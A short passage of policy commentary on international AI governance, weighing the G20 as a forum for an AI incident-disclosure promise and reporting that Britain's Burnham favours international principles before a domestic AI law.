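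The G20 is a sensible place to seek a promise to disclose incidents, because its members include the United States and China, which host the companies that a club of middle powers would struggle to influence. American and Chinese inspectors could examine models that developers use only internally, which the EU cannot do from Brussels, so the promise could help with the models that the AI Act misses. But G20 agreements normally rest on consensus and are not legally binding, so either government could weaken the text before signing it or ignore it afterwards.

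*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, published by Business Quarter in December, reports that Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. A parliamentary committee had asked for such a law in September. Waiting might help Britain avoid rules that conflict with those of its partners, but until Parliament passes an AI law, a developer that ignored the compact would not necessarily be breaking British law.
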